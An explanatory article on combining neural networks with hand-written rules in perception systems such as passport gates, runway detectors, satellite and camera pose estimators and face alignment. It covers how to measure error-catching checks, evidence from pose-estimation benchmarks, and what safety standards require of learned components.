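# Neural networks combined with hand-written rules in perception systems, and whether the combination is more reliable

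## What is combined, and what more reliable means

A hybrid perception system interprets camera images or other sensor signals with at least one neural network and at least one rule. The network is a program whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on examples. The rule is a condition or computation that a person wrote down. Automated passport gates, some emergency braking systems in cars, and experimental systems that find a runway in the view from a landing aircraft all combine the two. Engineers use networks for these tasks because nobody has managed to specify in pixels what a face or a pedestrian looks like. They add rules because networks make errors that are hard to predict, often with high confidence. Whether the rules make a system more reliable depends on which errors they remove and how one counts the images they reject.

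### A passport gate, from camera to door

A passport gate checks whether the person in front of the camera is the person in the photograph on the passport's chip. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, describes the steps in its *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015). Software finds the face in a video frame, crops it, and rotates the crop until the centres of the eyes are nearly level. A quality assessment picks the best image, which should have at least 90 pixels between the eyes. The gate then compares this image with the chip photograph and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. Otherwise, the process repeats with another frame until there is a match or the gate times out. If it times out, a border officer checks the traveller.

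The face experiments in *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms* (Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2023) used a chain of the same kind, built from published networks. RetinaFace, a trained network, detects the face and locates its landmarks, named points such as the eye centres. A hand-written computation aligns the image by moving, rotating and scaling it so that the landmarks fall on fixed positions. ArcFace, a second trained network, turns the aligned image into an embedding, a list of numbers. Hand-written arithmetic computes the distance between this list and the list for the other photograph, and a threshold turns the distance into a match or a non-match.

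Some steps combine hand-written and learned parts. A person writes the condition "distance below *t*", but the value of *t* comes from data. Frontex advises border agencies to choose *t* using images and results from their own gates, and not to rely only on the supplier's standard setting. Quality assessment is often mixed too. All five face quality algorithms that Schlett and colleagues tested use trained networks to produce the score, so the engineer sets only the cut-off below which the gate refuses an image.

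### What makes a step a rule

A trained network is deterministic, like the written steps, although people often describe it as random. Once its weights are fixed, it is a long sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions, so the same pixels give the same embedding, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. The output is random only if engineers add randomness. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this, called Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times on one image, switches off random parts of it each time, and treats the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. An ordinary gate has no such added randomness, but it may still accept a traveller it rejected a second earlier, because the second frame differs from the first.

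Unlike a network's learned limits, a rule is written down by a person, and others can inspect it. An engineer can read "refuse if the eyes are less than 90 pixels apart", work out which images will trigger it, and test both sides of the boundary. Nobody can read the equivalent boundary off the weights of ArcFace. A network's limits stay unclear because it learned them from examples, and Ferreira and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to safety guarantees.

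The difference matters for approval because engineers can verify and certify rule-based checks on operating conditions, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). They built one for a network that locates the runway during landing. The check accepts an image only if six numbers describing the aircraft's position and attitude lie within stated ranges. For example, the distance to the runway must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, and the roll must be no more than 10 degrees either way.

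A readable rule may still leave out something important. The operating domain that Dario and colleagues wrote for the runway detector, which lists the conditions under which it should work, also requires clear daylight and no fog or rain. Their check tests none of this because the dataset contained no weather information, so an aircraft in fog could pass all six tests. A reviewer can at least find this gap easily by comparing the written domain with the written check.

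### Where a rule can sit

A gate, in the technical sense, is a rule that accepts or refuses the input before recognition. The passport gate's quality cut-off and the position check on the landing aircraft are both examples. A gate saves computation because the network doesn't have to process the inputs it refuses. But because it decides without the network's output, it will refuse some images that the network would have read correctly.

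Alignment takes place between two networks. It changes the image that the second one, the recognition network, receives, and therefore its answer. Unlike a check, it doesn't reject any results, so its benefit has to be measured by comparing the recognition network's error rate with and without alignment.

An output check runs after the network and tests whether its answer is consistent or physically possible. Ferreira and colleagues cite a monitor that looks for flickering, because a real object does not keep appearing and disappearing in successive video frames. Another monitor takes the regions into which the network has divided a street scene and compares them with distance points from a laser scanner. This comparison works for questions that are partly geometrical. They point out that simple sensor signals cannot adequately test answers to purely semantic questions. The identity of a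 face is such a question, since a laser can establish that a solid head is present but not whose it is.

A second channel is a separate path from sensor to decision that does not use the network's output. For a mobile robot in a factory, Ferreira and colleagues describe a rule that compares the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser senses. The same rule would be too cautious in a city car, because the laser cannot tell a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it need only slow down a little. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of such verifiable monitors a major bottleneck. To improve performance, they propose giving up part of the separation by letting the monitor use the network's output, which designers of these systems normally forbid, and they derive conditions under which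 the safety guarantee still holds.

Each of these checks needs a fallback, something the system does after a refusal. At the border, an officer takes over. In a vehicle, the usual choices are to hand control to the driver or to brake hard. Ferreira and colleagues argue that a handover is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway.

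*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys monitors of a network's inputs, internal values and outputs and concludes that no single one covers all the risks. Input monitors catch obvious anomalies but miss subtle ones. Output monitors work less well because the network is often confident when it is wrong. Monitors of internal values can find more, but most of them learn what is normal from recorded activations, so they add another learned component to the system rather than a hand-written rule.

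### Wrong answers and refusals

The passport gate can make two kinds of error. In a false accept, it matches an impostor to someone else's passport. In a false reject, it compares two photographs of the same person and finds no match. In a refusal, the gate makes no comparison, for example because the image is too dark. False rejects and refusals look the same to an honest traveller, since both end at the officer's desk, but engineers have to distinguish them because a looser threshold may fix a false reject but won't help with a dark image.

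Frontex sets different limits for the two kinds of error. The false accept rate, measured over comparisons with impostors, must be 0.1% or less. At that setting, the false reject rate, measured over comparisons with rightful holders, should not exceed 5%. Because impostors are rare, a single combined error rate would mostly reflect the inconvenience to honest travellers and hide the more dangerous false accepts. For example, if one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor, 10,000 travellers would produce about 500 false rejects and 0.001 false accepts at the permitted limits.

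Moving the threshold trades false accepts for false rejects, whereas adding a check trades wrong answers for refusals. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces the long theoretical history of the second tradeoff to Chow, who derived the best possible balance between errors and refusals when the relevant probabilities are known. Researchers now study this tradeoff for neural networks under the name selective classification.

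### Measuring what a check does

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for a check on a network. For a task where each answer is either right or wrong, they reduce to shares of all inputs:

- Safety gain is the share on which the network was wrong and the check refused its answer.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the network was wrong and the check let the answer through.
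- Availability cost is the share on which the network was right and the check refused its answer.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's own error rate, since the check either catches an error or misses it. A fourth figure, error among accepted, is the residual hazard divided by the share of inputs that the check accepted:

error among accepted = residual hazard / (1 − safety gain − availability cost)

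In an invented example, a network processes 1,000 images and gets 50 wrong. A check refuses 40 of the images, including 20 that the network got wrong, so the safety gain is 20/1,000, or 0.02. The other 30 errors pass, so the residual hazard is 0.03. The check also refuses 20 correct answers, an availability loss of 0.02. Of the 960 accepted images, 30 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted images is 3.1%, down from 5% without the check.

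*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) explains why both error among accepted and residual hazard are needed. Error among accepted, which the paper calls selective risk, gives a patient whose result the system has already accepted the chance that it is wrong. Residual hazard corresponds to the paper's generalized risk, the chance that any patient who arrives will receive a wrong result without warning, a "silent" failure. In the example the two figures are close, at 3.1% and 3%, but they move apart as the system refuses more inputs. The paper uses "coverage" for the share of inputs accepted, which is 96% in the example. In safety engineering, coverage can also mean the share of dangerous errors that a check catches and the fallback makes harmless, which is at most 40% here.

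The simple version of the measures assumes that all errors are equally bad and that refusing is always safe. Guerin and colleagues reject both as general assumptions. Misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 is far worse than misreading a limit of 30 as 20. Refusing can be dangerous when a drone has to make an emergency landing. If the check rejects a good landing zone, there may be no other, and the drone then stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. For such cases, their full definition compares the expected consequences with the check, without it, and with a perfect network, and the safety gain can be negative. The availability cost also depends on what is counted. In their simulated pedestrian test, it was 0.065 by images and 0.80 by driving time, because a single false alarm stopped the car permanently.

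### Random refusal as the baseline

Any check that refuses images will remove some errors, even if it chooses the images at random. If the network's error rate is *e* and a random check refuses a share *q* of the images, it removes *qe* errors per original image on average. The remaining (1 − *q*)*e* errors are spread over the accepted share 1 − *q*, so the error rate among accepted images is still *e*. Refusing 40 of the 1,000 images at random would have removed about 2 errors and left about 48 among 960, which is still 5%.

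| Treatment of the 1,000 images | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 40 refused at random (average) | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 5.0% |
| 40 refused by the check | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 3.1% |
| 40 refused, all of them errors | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0 | 1.0% |

Without this baseline, a lower residual hazard can make a useless check look effective. A system that refused half of all images at random would halve its residual hazard, to 0.025, but the answers it gave would be as unreliable as before. A check is better than random refusal only if errors are more common among the images it refuses than among all images. In the example, half of the refused images were errors, compared with one in twenty overall.

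Schlett and colleagues demonstrated the baseline with simulated quality scores. They drew 100 sets of random scores, started from an error of 5%, and discarded comparisons in order of score. The average of the 100 curves stayed near 5%. *Face Image Quality Assessment* (2020), a survey of the field, accordingly treats the error rate without any refusals as the practical worst case for a quality algorithm. Single draws scatter around the average, which matters for small tests. Among 40 randomly refused images, four or more errors would turn up roughly one time in seven, so catching four would be weak evidence that a check was better than random refusal. A check can also do worse than random refusal. If it refused 40 images that the network had read correctly, the error rate among accepted images would rise to 5.2%.

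### Fewer failures, or different ones

One hypothesis about hybrid systems is that they fail less often. This requires rules that detect errors much better than chance and a fallback that handles those errors safely. The rival hypothesis is that hybrids mainly fail differently. In the example, wrong answers drop from 50 to 30, but correct answers also drop, from 950 to 930, and 40 images get no answer. If refusals count as failures, failures rise from 50 to 70. Because the hybrid gives 20 fewer wrong answers but 40 more refusals, it is better only if a wrong answer is more than twice as bad as a refusal. A false accept at the border easily meets that condition when an officer is standing by to handle refusals. It is much less clear that a wrong answer meets it for a car on a motorway, where a refusal may mean an emergency stop.

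Hand-written steps can also introduce errors. If the detector misplaces an eye centre, the alignment formula will rotate the face to the wrong angle, and the recognition network may then reject a traveller whom it would have matched from the original image. Error counts with and without the rule can show whether failures became rarer, but finding out whether the kinds of failure changed requires examining the remaining failures individually.

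## Deciding which steps to learn and which to write by hand

For each step between the camera and the final answer, a designer can train a network or write a rule. Engineers call a system modular if it splits the work into separate steps, as the passport gate does with detection, alignment, comparison and decision. They call it end-to-end if a single network computes the answer from the raw images.

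Much of the best evidence on this choice comes from pose estimation, the task of working out the position and orientation of a camera or object. Researchers have built pose estimators that use hand-written geometry, learned steps, or both, and they can measure the errors of all three kinds in centimetres and degrees.

### Reasons to write a step by hand

The clearest reason is that engineers already know the relation exactly. An ideal camera maps a point at distance *Z* and sideways offset *X* to a pixel offset *u* from the image centre:

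u = f X / Z

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels. Suppose *f* is 1,000 and a satellite 2 metres wide spans 100 pixels, so its distance is 1,000 × 2 / 100 = 20 metres. If the measurement is one pixel short, the result is 20.2 metres, so the engineer can also use the formula to work out how much a measurement error matters. A full pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for rotation. Each landmark supplies two equations, so three landmarks narrow the pose to a few candidates, and a fourth is normally enough to identify the correct one. Finding the pose from landmarks in this way is called the Perspective-n-Point problem, or PnP. Solvers usually run inside RANSAC, a procedure that computes poses from small random sets of landmarks and keeps the pose that fits the most landmarks.

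Scarce training data are another reason to write a step by hand. *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (Kisantal, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset with 12,000 computer-generated training images of a satellite and only five labelled photographs of a mock-up. Photographs taken in orbit are even harder to get, because a camera rarely comes close to another satellite. A PnP solver needs no training images, only the positions of the landmarks on the satellite. Seven teams in the competition that used this dataset reconstructed those positions from 10 to 20 hand-picked images. Because the solver handles perspective, their networks didn't have to learn it, though they still had to learn what landmarks such as antenna tips look like.

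Some steps must also meet a safety standard. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) reviewed the software techniques in the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Of the 34 techniques for individual software units, about 40% do not apply to a trained model. One forbids using the same variable name for several purposes, and a network has no variable names. All 34 apply to a PnP solver, which is ordinary code. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard could require conventional programming wherever people can specify a function completely. Pedestrian recognition can't be specified completely, but a partial specification can still help. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall removes some false detections.

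A hand-written step can also show the user what went wrong. If a gate measures 60 pixels between a traveller's eyes but needs 90, it can display a message to step closer, whereas a learned quality score of 0.3 doesn't show the traveller what to change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends building this kind of feedback into the interface between steps, so that a component reports "unknown" or "degraded" along with its uncertainty.

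Separate steps also make faults easier to trace. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (Park and D'Amico, 2024) describes a system that crops the image around a satellite, uses a network to locate the satellite's landmarks, and then computes the pose by solving PnP. If the pose is wrong, an engineer can draw the crop and the landmarks on the image and look for the earliest mistake. An end-to-end network may develop something like these stages internally, but Salay and colleagues warn that its structure can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain it on slightly different data. Faults are harder to trace when one step has adapted to another, as when a face recogniser has been trained only on crops from one alignment method.

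### Reasons to learn the whole chain

Every interface between a learned step and a hand-written one discards information. When a network passes on only the image coordinates of eleven landmarks, the PnP solver receives 22 numbers and cannot use anything else in the image, such as the shading on a solar panel. Designers can have the network pass on more. Park and D'Amico's network produces a heatmap for each landmark, a grid of scores whose peak marks the likely position. The spread around the peak indicates how uncertain that position is, so a suitable PnP solver can give less weight to landmarks with a wider spread.

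Adding a step can also preserve detail. The competition images had 1,920 × 1,200 pixels, and shrinking one to 224 × 224, a common input size for networks, leaves about 2% of the pixels. Kisantal and colleagues compared eight entries that predicted the pose directly. Four of them located the satellite in a separate step, which allows a system to crop the image before shrinking it and so keep detail that would otherwise be lost. Their mean orientation error was 29.7°, compared with 48.0° for the four without that step. The two groups' position errors were nearly identical.

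Hand-written cases also accumulate. *GPA-VGGT* (2026) lists the conditions that degrade classical geometric pipelines outdoors, including moving objects, changes in appearance and repetitive structures. An engineer can write an exception for each, but exceptions interact, and twenty that can each be on or off independently allow about a million combinations. With a network, the engineer can instead collect examples of the difficult condition and continue training. In *VGGT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) present this as an advantage of their network, which reconstructs a scene's geometry from photographs. The network doesn't support fisheye lenses. They expect, but did not test, that further training would fix this with few changes to the design, whereas older methods would need extensive re-engineering.

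The third argument is that training the steps jointly can improve all of them. Training a landmark detector alone penalizes every pixel of error equally, even though some errors barely change the final pose. VGGT learns camera poses, depth and the movement of points between images together, and Wang and colleagues measured how much each task contributed to the accuracy of its 3D points. The error was 0.709 with all the tasks, 0.727 without depth, 0.790 without point tracking and 0.834 without camera poses.

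VGGT's 3D points were more accurate when computed with a hand-written formula than when the network output them directly. Applying the projection formula to the network's depth and camera predictions gave an error of 0.677, compared with 0.709 for the direct output. Engineers can also include hand-written geometry in joint training if they write the geometric optimisation in differentiable form, so that training signals can pass through it. Wang and colleagues found this promising in small trials but left it out of VGGT because it made each training step about four times slower.

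### Camera pose with and without geometry

The most careful comparison of the older designs is *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*, by Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019). They tested pose regression, in which a network takes a photograph of a known scene and directly outputs the camera's position and orientation. Their hand-written baseline was Active Search, which matches hand-designed image features to a 3D model of the scene and then solves for the pose.

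One experiment used images rendered from a 3D model of a shop front. With 203 training images, the median position error of MapNet, one of the regression networks, was 1.07 metres. With 9,412 images it fell to 0.33 metres. Active Search used only the original 203 viewpoints and had an error of 0.01 metres. A lack of images therefore explains some of the gap, but MapNet was still far less accurate than Active Search when trained on 46 times as many images.

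Their results on real photographs also include DSAC++, a hybrid whose network predicts which 3D point each patch of the image shows. Hand-written geometry then computes the pose from those points. The table gives median errors for four scenes in Cambridge. AnchorNet had the lowest position errors among the regression networks.

| Scene | AnchorNet: learned pose | Active Search: written features and geometry | DSAC++: learned points, written geometry |
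|---|---|---|---|
| King's College | 57 cm, 0.88° | 42 cm, 0.55° | 18 cm, 0.3° |
| Old Hospital | 121 cm, 2.55° | 44 cm, 1.01° | 20 cm, 0.3° |
| Shop Facade | 52 cm, 2.27° | 12 cm, 0.40° | 6 cm, 0.3° |
| St Mary's Church | 104 cm, 2.69° | 19 cm, 0.54° | 13 cm, 0.4° |

The hybrid was the most accurate in all four scenes. The systems differ in more than one way, so the table can't isolate the effect of the geometry. The ranking also doesn't hold for every scene. On an indoor staircase with repeating steps, DSAC++ was off by 9 cm and Active Search by 3 cm.

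Sattler and colleagues also worked out why regression struggles. The last layer of such a network computes the camera position as a weighted sum:

position = b + α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ

Training fixes the vectors *b* and *c*, and the image determines the weights α. If every training photograph comes from a single straight line, the network can fit them all with vectors that only produce positions on that line, and it then cannot place a camera anywhere else. The researchers filmed while riding up an escalator and tested on film from the parallel escalator going down. Both regression networks placed the test camera on the upward escalator, while Active Search handled the change well.

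The two designs can also fail differently. A regression network always outputs a pose, however unfamiliar the photograph. Active Search sometimes gave inaccurate poses when a photograph overlapped little with the training images, but in other cases it found too few matches and gave no pose. A geometric step can therefore lead a system to return no pose in some cases where it would otherwise return a wrong one, without a separate check.

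### The satellite competitions

The European Space Agency and Stanford University ran their first satellite pose competition in 2019, and 48 teams entered. Teams that used PnP took the first two places. Among the leading entries, the mean orientation error was 1.31° with PnP and 9.76° without it. But the teams also used different networks, image sizes and training methods, so the competition was not a controlled test of PnP. The third-placed team predicted the pose directly and had an error of 2.49°, slightly lower than the 2.62° of the organisers' own PnP system. Another PnP entry came tenth, with an error of 35.9°.

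The ranking used computer-generated images. The organisers also scored the entries on 300 photographs of a mock-up, adding the orientation error in radians to the position error as a fraction of the distance. The winner's score worsened from 0.009 to 0.375, while the third-placed direct method scored 0.156. The runner-up, which used PnP, had the best score on the photographs, 0.114. Exact geometry protects only partly against misplaced landmarks, because the solver computes the pose from the network's wrong inputs.

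The 2021 competition focused mainly on this change of imagery. *Satellite Pose Estimation Competition 2021* records 36 participating teams. They had labels only for the computer-generated images, and the organisers ranked them on photographs of a mock-up under two kinds of lighting. According to Park and D'Amico, designs based on landmark heatmaps won first places in both 2019 and 2021. Both winners in 2021 also trained an extra network to tell generated images from photographs, and used it to train the pose network to produce outputs that looked more alike for both. Such training needs unlabelled images from the test conditions, which a real mission wouldn't have before it reached its target.

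### Networks that output geometry directly

These results are now out of date, because newer networks have learned much of the geometry themselves. One of these, VGGT, has about 1.2 billion parameters and takes from one to a few hundred images. It outputs the camera poses, the depth of each pixel and a 3D model of the scene in a single pass. Unlike the networks in the 2019 study, it doesn't need training on each new scene.

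Wang and colleagues compared it with COLMAP, the most widely used classical reconstruction program, run with learned image matching. They took ten images per scene and scored the relative camera poses from 0 to 100, with more credit for smaller angular errors and none for errors above 30°. None of the methods were trained on RealEstate10K, but the learned ones were trained on CO3Dv2. VGGSfM, in the second row of the table, combines learned tracking with geometric optimisation.

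| Method | RealEstate10K | CO3Dv2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLMAP with learned matching | 45.2 | 25.3 | about 15 s |
| VGGSfM v2 | 78.9 | 83.4 | about 10 s |
| VGGT alone | 85.3 | 88.2 | about 0.2 s |
| VGGT with bundle adjustment | 93.5 | 91.8 | about 1.8 s |

VGGT beat both older designs without any hand-written optimisation, and was far faster. Its results improved further with bundle adjustment, a hand-written procedure that adjusts all the cameras and 3D points together until the points project as closely as possible to where they appear in the images. On RealEstate10K, this step closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score and added 1.6 seconds.

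Classical methods do better in stricter tests. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) counted poses within 1° and 5 cm, as well as within looser limits. The single-pass networks were much faster than classical reconstruction but significantly less accurate, and many scenes needed more than the 40 gigabytes of graphics memory available. Part of the disagreement with the VGGT results probably comes from the scoring, since a scale that extends to 30° gives credit for roughly correct poses. The results also depend on the choice of scenes. In *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (2026), Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys find that the networks do better than classical methods where surfaces have little texture, images barely overlap or buildings are symmetrical, but typically do worse in ordinary scenes. Their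 own system combines networks with classical methods.

In the projection formula, an object's size in a drone image depends on both the drone's height and the camera's focal length. A car 2 metres long spans 40 pixels from a height of 50 metres if the focal length is 1,000 pixels, and also from 100 metres if the focal length is 2,000 pixels. *UAVFF3D* (2026) identifies this ambiguity between height and field of view as one of two main causes of failure on drone images, along with slanted views. A network that receives only the image may have to rely on patterns learned from the cameras in its training data. An engineer who knows the focal length can put it into the formula.

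*FoundationVIO* (2026) points out that such a network's estimate of scale can also drift along a long route, because nothing forces its separate passes to agree. Some newer networks carry a learned memory from one image to the next, but engineers have no straightforward way to correct that memory when the camera returns to a known place. The successors of VGGT have not removed the need for hand-written steps on long routes. *FFVO* (2026) uses π³, one of those successors, and trains additional layers to estimate motion over long sequences, but it still joins the segments with a separate optimisation for routes of several kilometres.

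Direct regression in a known scene has also improved. On the indoor 7-Scenes dataset, position errors in 2019 averaged about 9 cm for AnchorNet and about 4 cm for DSAC++. *GeLoc3r* (2025) reports 6 cm for PMNet, a newer regression network, and *ULF-Loc* (2026), which uses an explicit 3D model of the scene, reports 0.7 cm. Some recent papers score against different reference poses, so comparisons across the years are rough. *GRLoc* (2025) reduced position errors on the Cambridge scenes by over a third compared with earlier regression networks. However, when a further step refined the pose against a rendered view of the scene, the GRLoc network and a less accurate one gave similar results. Both initial guesses were good enough for that step, and the quality of the rendered scene then limited the accuracy.

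### The dispute over driving

Car makers disagree about the same choice, with less public evidence. Tesla announced in the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, which reached customers in early 2024, that a single end-to-end network now handled driving on city streets. According to Tesla, the network was trained on millions of video clips and replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. This is the strongest commercial version of the argument about accumulated cases. But the number of lines removed doesn't measure how often the software makes errors, and the notes did not compare the safety of the two versions.

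Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to many car makers, keeps separate modules and written driving rules, and so has a commercial interest in defending that design. Two of its leaders, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, published a theoretical case for the design in 2016. Salay and colleagues cite it for the claim that end-to-end training can, in some cases, need exponentially more examples than a system with a programmed structure. Mobileye has since added that a network trained to imitate drivers also picks up common bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs. Engineers then have to filter these out of the training data, so they still do some of the work by hand, but in preparing the data instead of programming the car.

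The disagreement is largely about rare events. A large fleet can supply examples of almost any common situation, but a dangerous situation may occur too rarely to train on or test. A hand-written module has a similar problem, because its programmer has to think of the situation in advance. Some makers avoid choosing by running a rule-based channel beside the network.

### What safety documents ask of a learned part

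ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify each software component completely and then verify the code against the specification. Salay and colleagues concluded in 2017 that a training set violates this assumption because it is always incomplete. They recommended allowing learning inside individual components, discouraging end-to-end designs, and requiring fault tolerance where the risk is high. Designers should assume that a learned component will sometimes fail.

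Later documents allow for learned components. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, gives guidance rather than binding requirements. It sorts AI technology by how far existing safety standards can apply to it. It also has a separate use case for equipment controlled by an AI system but protected by conventional, non-AI safety functions. In this arrangement, a hand-written supervisor can enforce a limit, such as a maximum speed near people, and engineers can develop that supervisor under the existing standards. The supervisor protects only against hazards it can detect in time to prevent.

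ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262. It addresses harm from wrong outputs even when no hardware or code has malfunctioned, which is how perception networks normally fail. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI part, show that their data suit those requirements, argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching the system in use. They can use design measures such as redundancy and monitoring.

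The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine-learning concept paper in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. In it, EASA asks for "learning assurance", a documented process for managing data, training the model and verifying the result. This replaces tracing each line of code to a requirement. EASA also asks for inputs to be monitored to check that they stay within the limits for which the developer has shown adequate performance. The hand-written position check on the runway detector is one way to do part of this monitoring. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

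### A decision procedure

A designer can take the steps of a planned system one at a time and ask the following questions.

1. Can someone write down the correct output for every valid input? For the projection of a known point the answer is yes, and a formula is the natural starting point. For "is this a pedestrian?" it is no, so the step needs learning, and rules can only filter its results.
2. Are the inputs to the formula accurate enough? The designer should add realistic errors, such as landmarks that are two pixels off or a wrong focal length, and see how far the output moves. If the errors ruin the result, the effort belongs in the earlier step.
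3. Does the rule reduce errors at the end of the whole chain? Both versions should run on the same images, including images from conditions absent from the training data, with refusals counted separately from wrong answers.
4. Would a learned first guess with a written refinement beat both? In the VGGT tests it did, but it took nine times as long as the network alone, which may be too slow for a moving vehicle.
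5. If the results are close, does anyone need to inspect the step, certify it or explain its refusals to a user? Then the rule is the better choice. If nobody does, and the list of exceptions grows with every test, the designer should learn the step.

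## Building the landmark and alignment step in face recognition

A face recognition network works best on images like those in its training set. Engineers usually train these networks on aligned faces, so new photographs need the same alignment. The alignment formula takes only a few lines of code, but its inputs are landmark positions from another network, and it cannot detect errors in them.

### From photograph to embedding

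A detector first draws a box around the face. In most current systems it also locates five landmarks: the centres of the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. RetinaFace does both with one network, while the older MTCNN uses three small networks in sequence, as Kim, Su and colleagues (2024) explain in *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition*. Many earlier detectors started from an average face shape and moved its points in small steps until the image around them resembled the training examples. Even these detectors learned from labelled faces, and the hand-written part begins after the landmarks have been located.

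The next step is to fit a similarity transform, which can scale, rotate and shift the image but cannot stretch or mirror it. It moves a point (*x*, *y*) in the photograph to a point (*u*, *v*) in the crop:

u = a x − b y + t₁

v = b x + a y + t₂

Here *a* = *s* cos θ and *b* = *s* sin θ, where *s* is the scale and θ the rotation, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the shifts. The template gives a target position (*p*, *q*) for each landmark. AbdAlmageed, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Face Recognition Using Deep Multi-Pose Representations*, choose the transform that minimises the sum of the squared distances between the moved landmarks and their targets. This problem has an exact solution. If *x′*, *y′*, *p′* and *q′* are the coordinates after subtracting their averages over all the landmarks, then

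a = Σ(x′p′ + y′q′) / Σ(x′² + y′²)

b = Σ(x′q′ − y′p′) / Σ(x′² + y′²)

The shifts then follow from the requirement that the average landmark lands on the average target.

The program fills in the crop, usually 112 × 112 pixels, one pixel at a time. For each pixel, it reverses the transform to find the matching point in the photograph and blends the colours of the four pixels nearest to it. The finished crop then goes to the recognition network.

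### A worked example

Suppose the detector places the eyes at (210, 240) and (290, 250), counting pixels from the top left corner of the photograph. The template wants them about 35 pixels apart and level, at (38.3, 51.6) and (73.5, 51.6). Using only the eyes, the centred coordinates are 40 and 5 pixels either side of the average in the photograph, and 17.6 and 0 in the template:

a = (2 × 40 × 17.6) / (2 × (40² + 5²)) = 1,408 / 3,250 = 0.433

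b = −(2 × 5 × 17.6) / 3,250 = −0.054

The scale is √(a² + b²), or about 0.44, and the rotation is about 7.1 degrees, which levels the eyes. The shifts are −65.7 and −41.0 pixels.

Suppose the detector puts the right-hand eye 5 pixels too low, at (290, 255). The formula then gives a tilt of 10.6 degrees, and the alignment step turns the face 3.5 degrees too far. The mouth is about 40 pixels below the eyes in the crop, so the extra rotation moves it about 2.5 pixels sideways relative to the midpoint between the eyes.

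The alignment calculation does not reveal when the detector has misplaced an eye. Two eye positions give four equations for four unknowns, so the fit is exact wherever the detector puts them. If the detector marks a nostril as an eye, the formula still produces a crop of the right size, with the nostril where the eye should be. The recognition network was not trained on such crops, but it still computes an embedding, which is then compared as usual.

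Five landmarks give ten equations for the same four unknowns, so one bad landmark has less influence. If the other four are correct and the face has the same proportions as the template, the 5-pixel error rotates the crop by only about 0.9 degrees. The fit is also no longer exact, so an output check can test the size of the misfit. But the extra landmarks don't help if the detector places all five on a bystander's face.

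The transform aligns turned heads poorly even when the landmarks are correct, because it can rotate a face only within the image plane. When a head turns 60 degrees to the side, the eyes appear about half as far apart, so a formula that used only the eyes would make the face about twice as large as it should be and push the mouth outside the crop. With five landmarks, the face would be about 14% too large, assuming the face is flat. In practice, the landmarks are often wrong too. *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization* (2025) reports that the standard five-landmark alignment often fails at extreme angles because detectors locate the landmarks inaccurately and inconsistently.

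### Early evidence that alignment helps

The first deep-learning systems differed in how much they relied on alignment. DeepFace, which Facebook presented in 2014, fitted a 3D model to each face and used it to turn the face towards the camera. A year later, Google's FaceNet tried to make explicit alignment unnecessary by training on more than 200 million images of 8 million people. *Towards End-to-End Face Recognition through Alignment Learning* (Zhong, Chen and Huang, 2017) reports that FaceNet's developers still found that aligning the test images could increase accuracy. It also cites a network by Parkhi and colleagues that gained 1% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) when the test images were aligned. LFW tests whether a system can tell if two everyday photographs show the same person. The best systems at the time were right in about 99% of cases, so one percentage point was a large share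 of the remaining errors.

### Choosing a landmark detector

Developers usually judge a landmark detector by how closely its points match those that people marked by hand. *FacePoseNet* (Chang, Tran and colleagues, 2017) instead judged detectors by how accurately the system recognized faces when using each one. It kept the recognition network fixed and changed only the method of estimating the head's pose. The paper's own method, also called FacePoseNet, is a network that outputs the pose directly, without detecting landmarks.

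The table shows landmark errors on 300W, a set of photographs with hand-marked landmarks, alongside recognition on IJB-B, a benchmark with many near-profile faces. The last column gives the share of genuine pairs the system accepted when its threshold was set to accept 0.01% of impostor pairs.

| Method | Mean landmark error, as a share of eye distance | Genuine pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 6.1% | 67.6% |
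| OpenFace | 7.0% | 54.8% |
| Dlib | 8.0% | 78.1% |
| FacePoseNet | 10.4% | 83.2% |
| CLNF | 11.1% | 74.1% |
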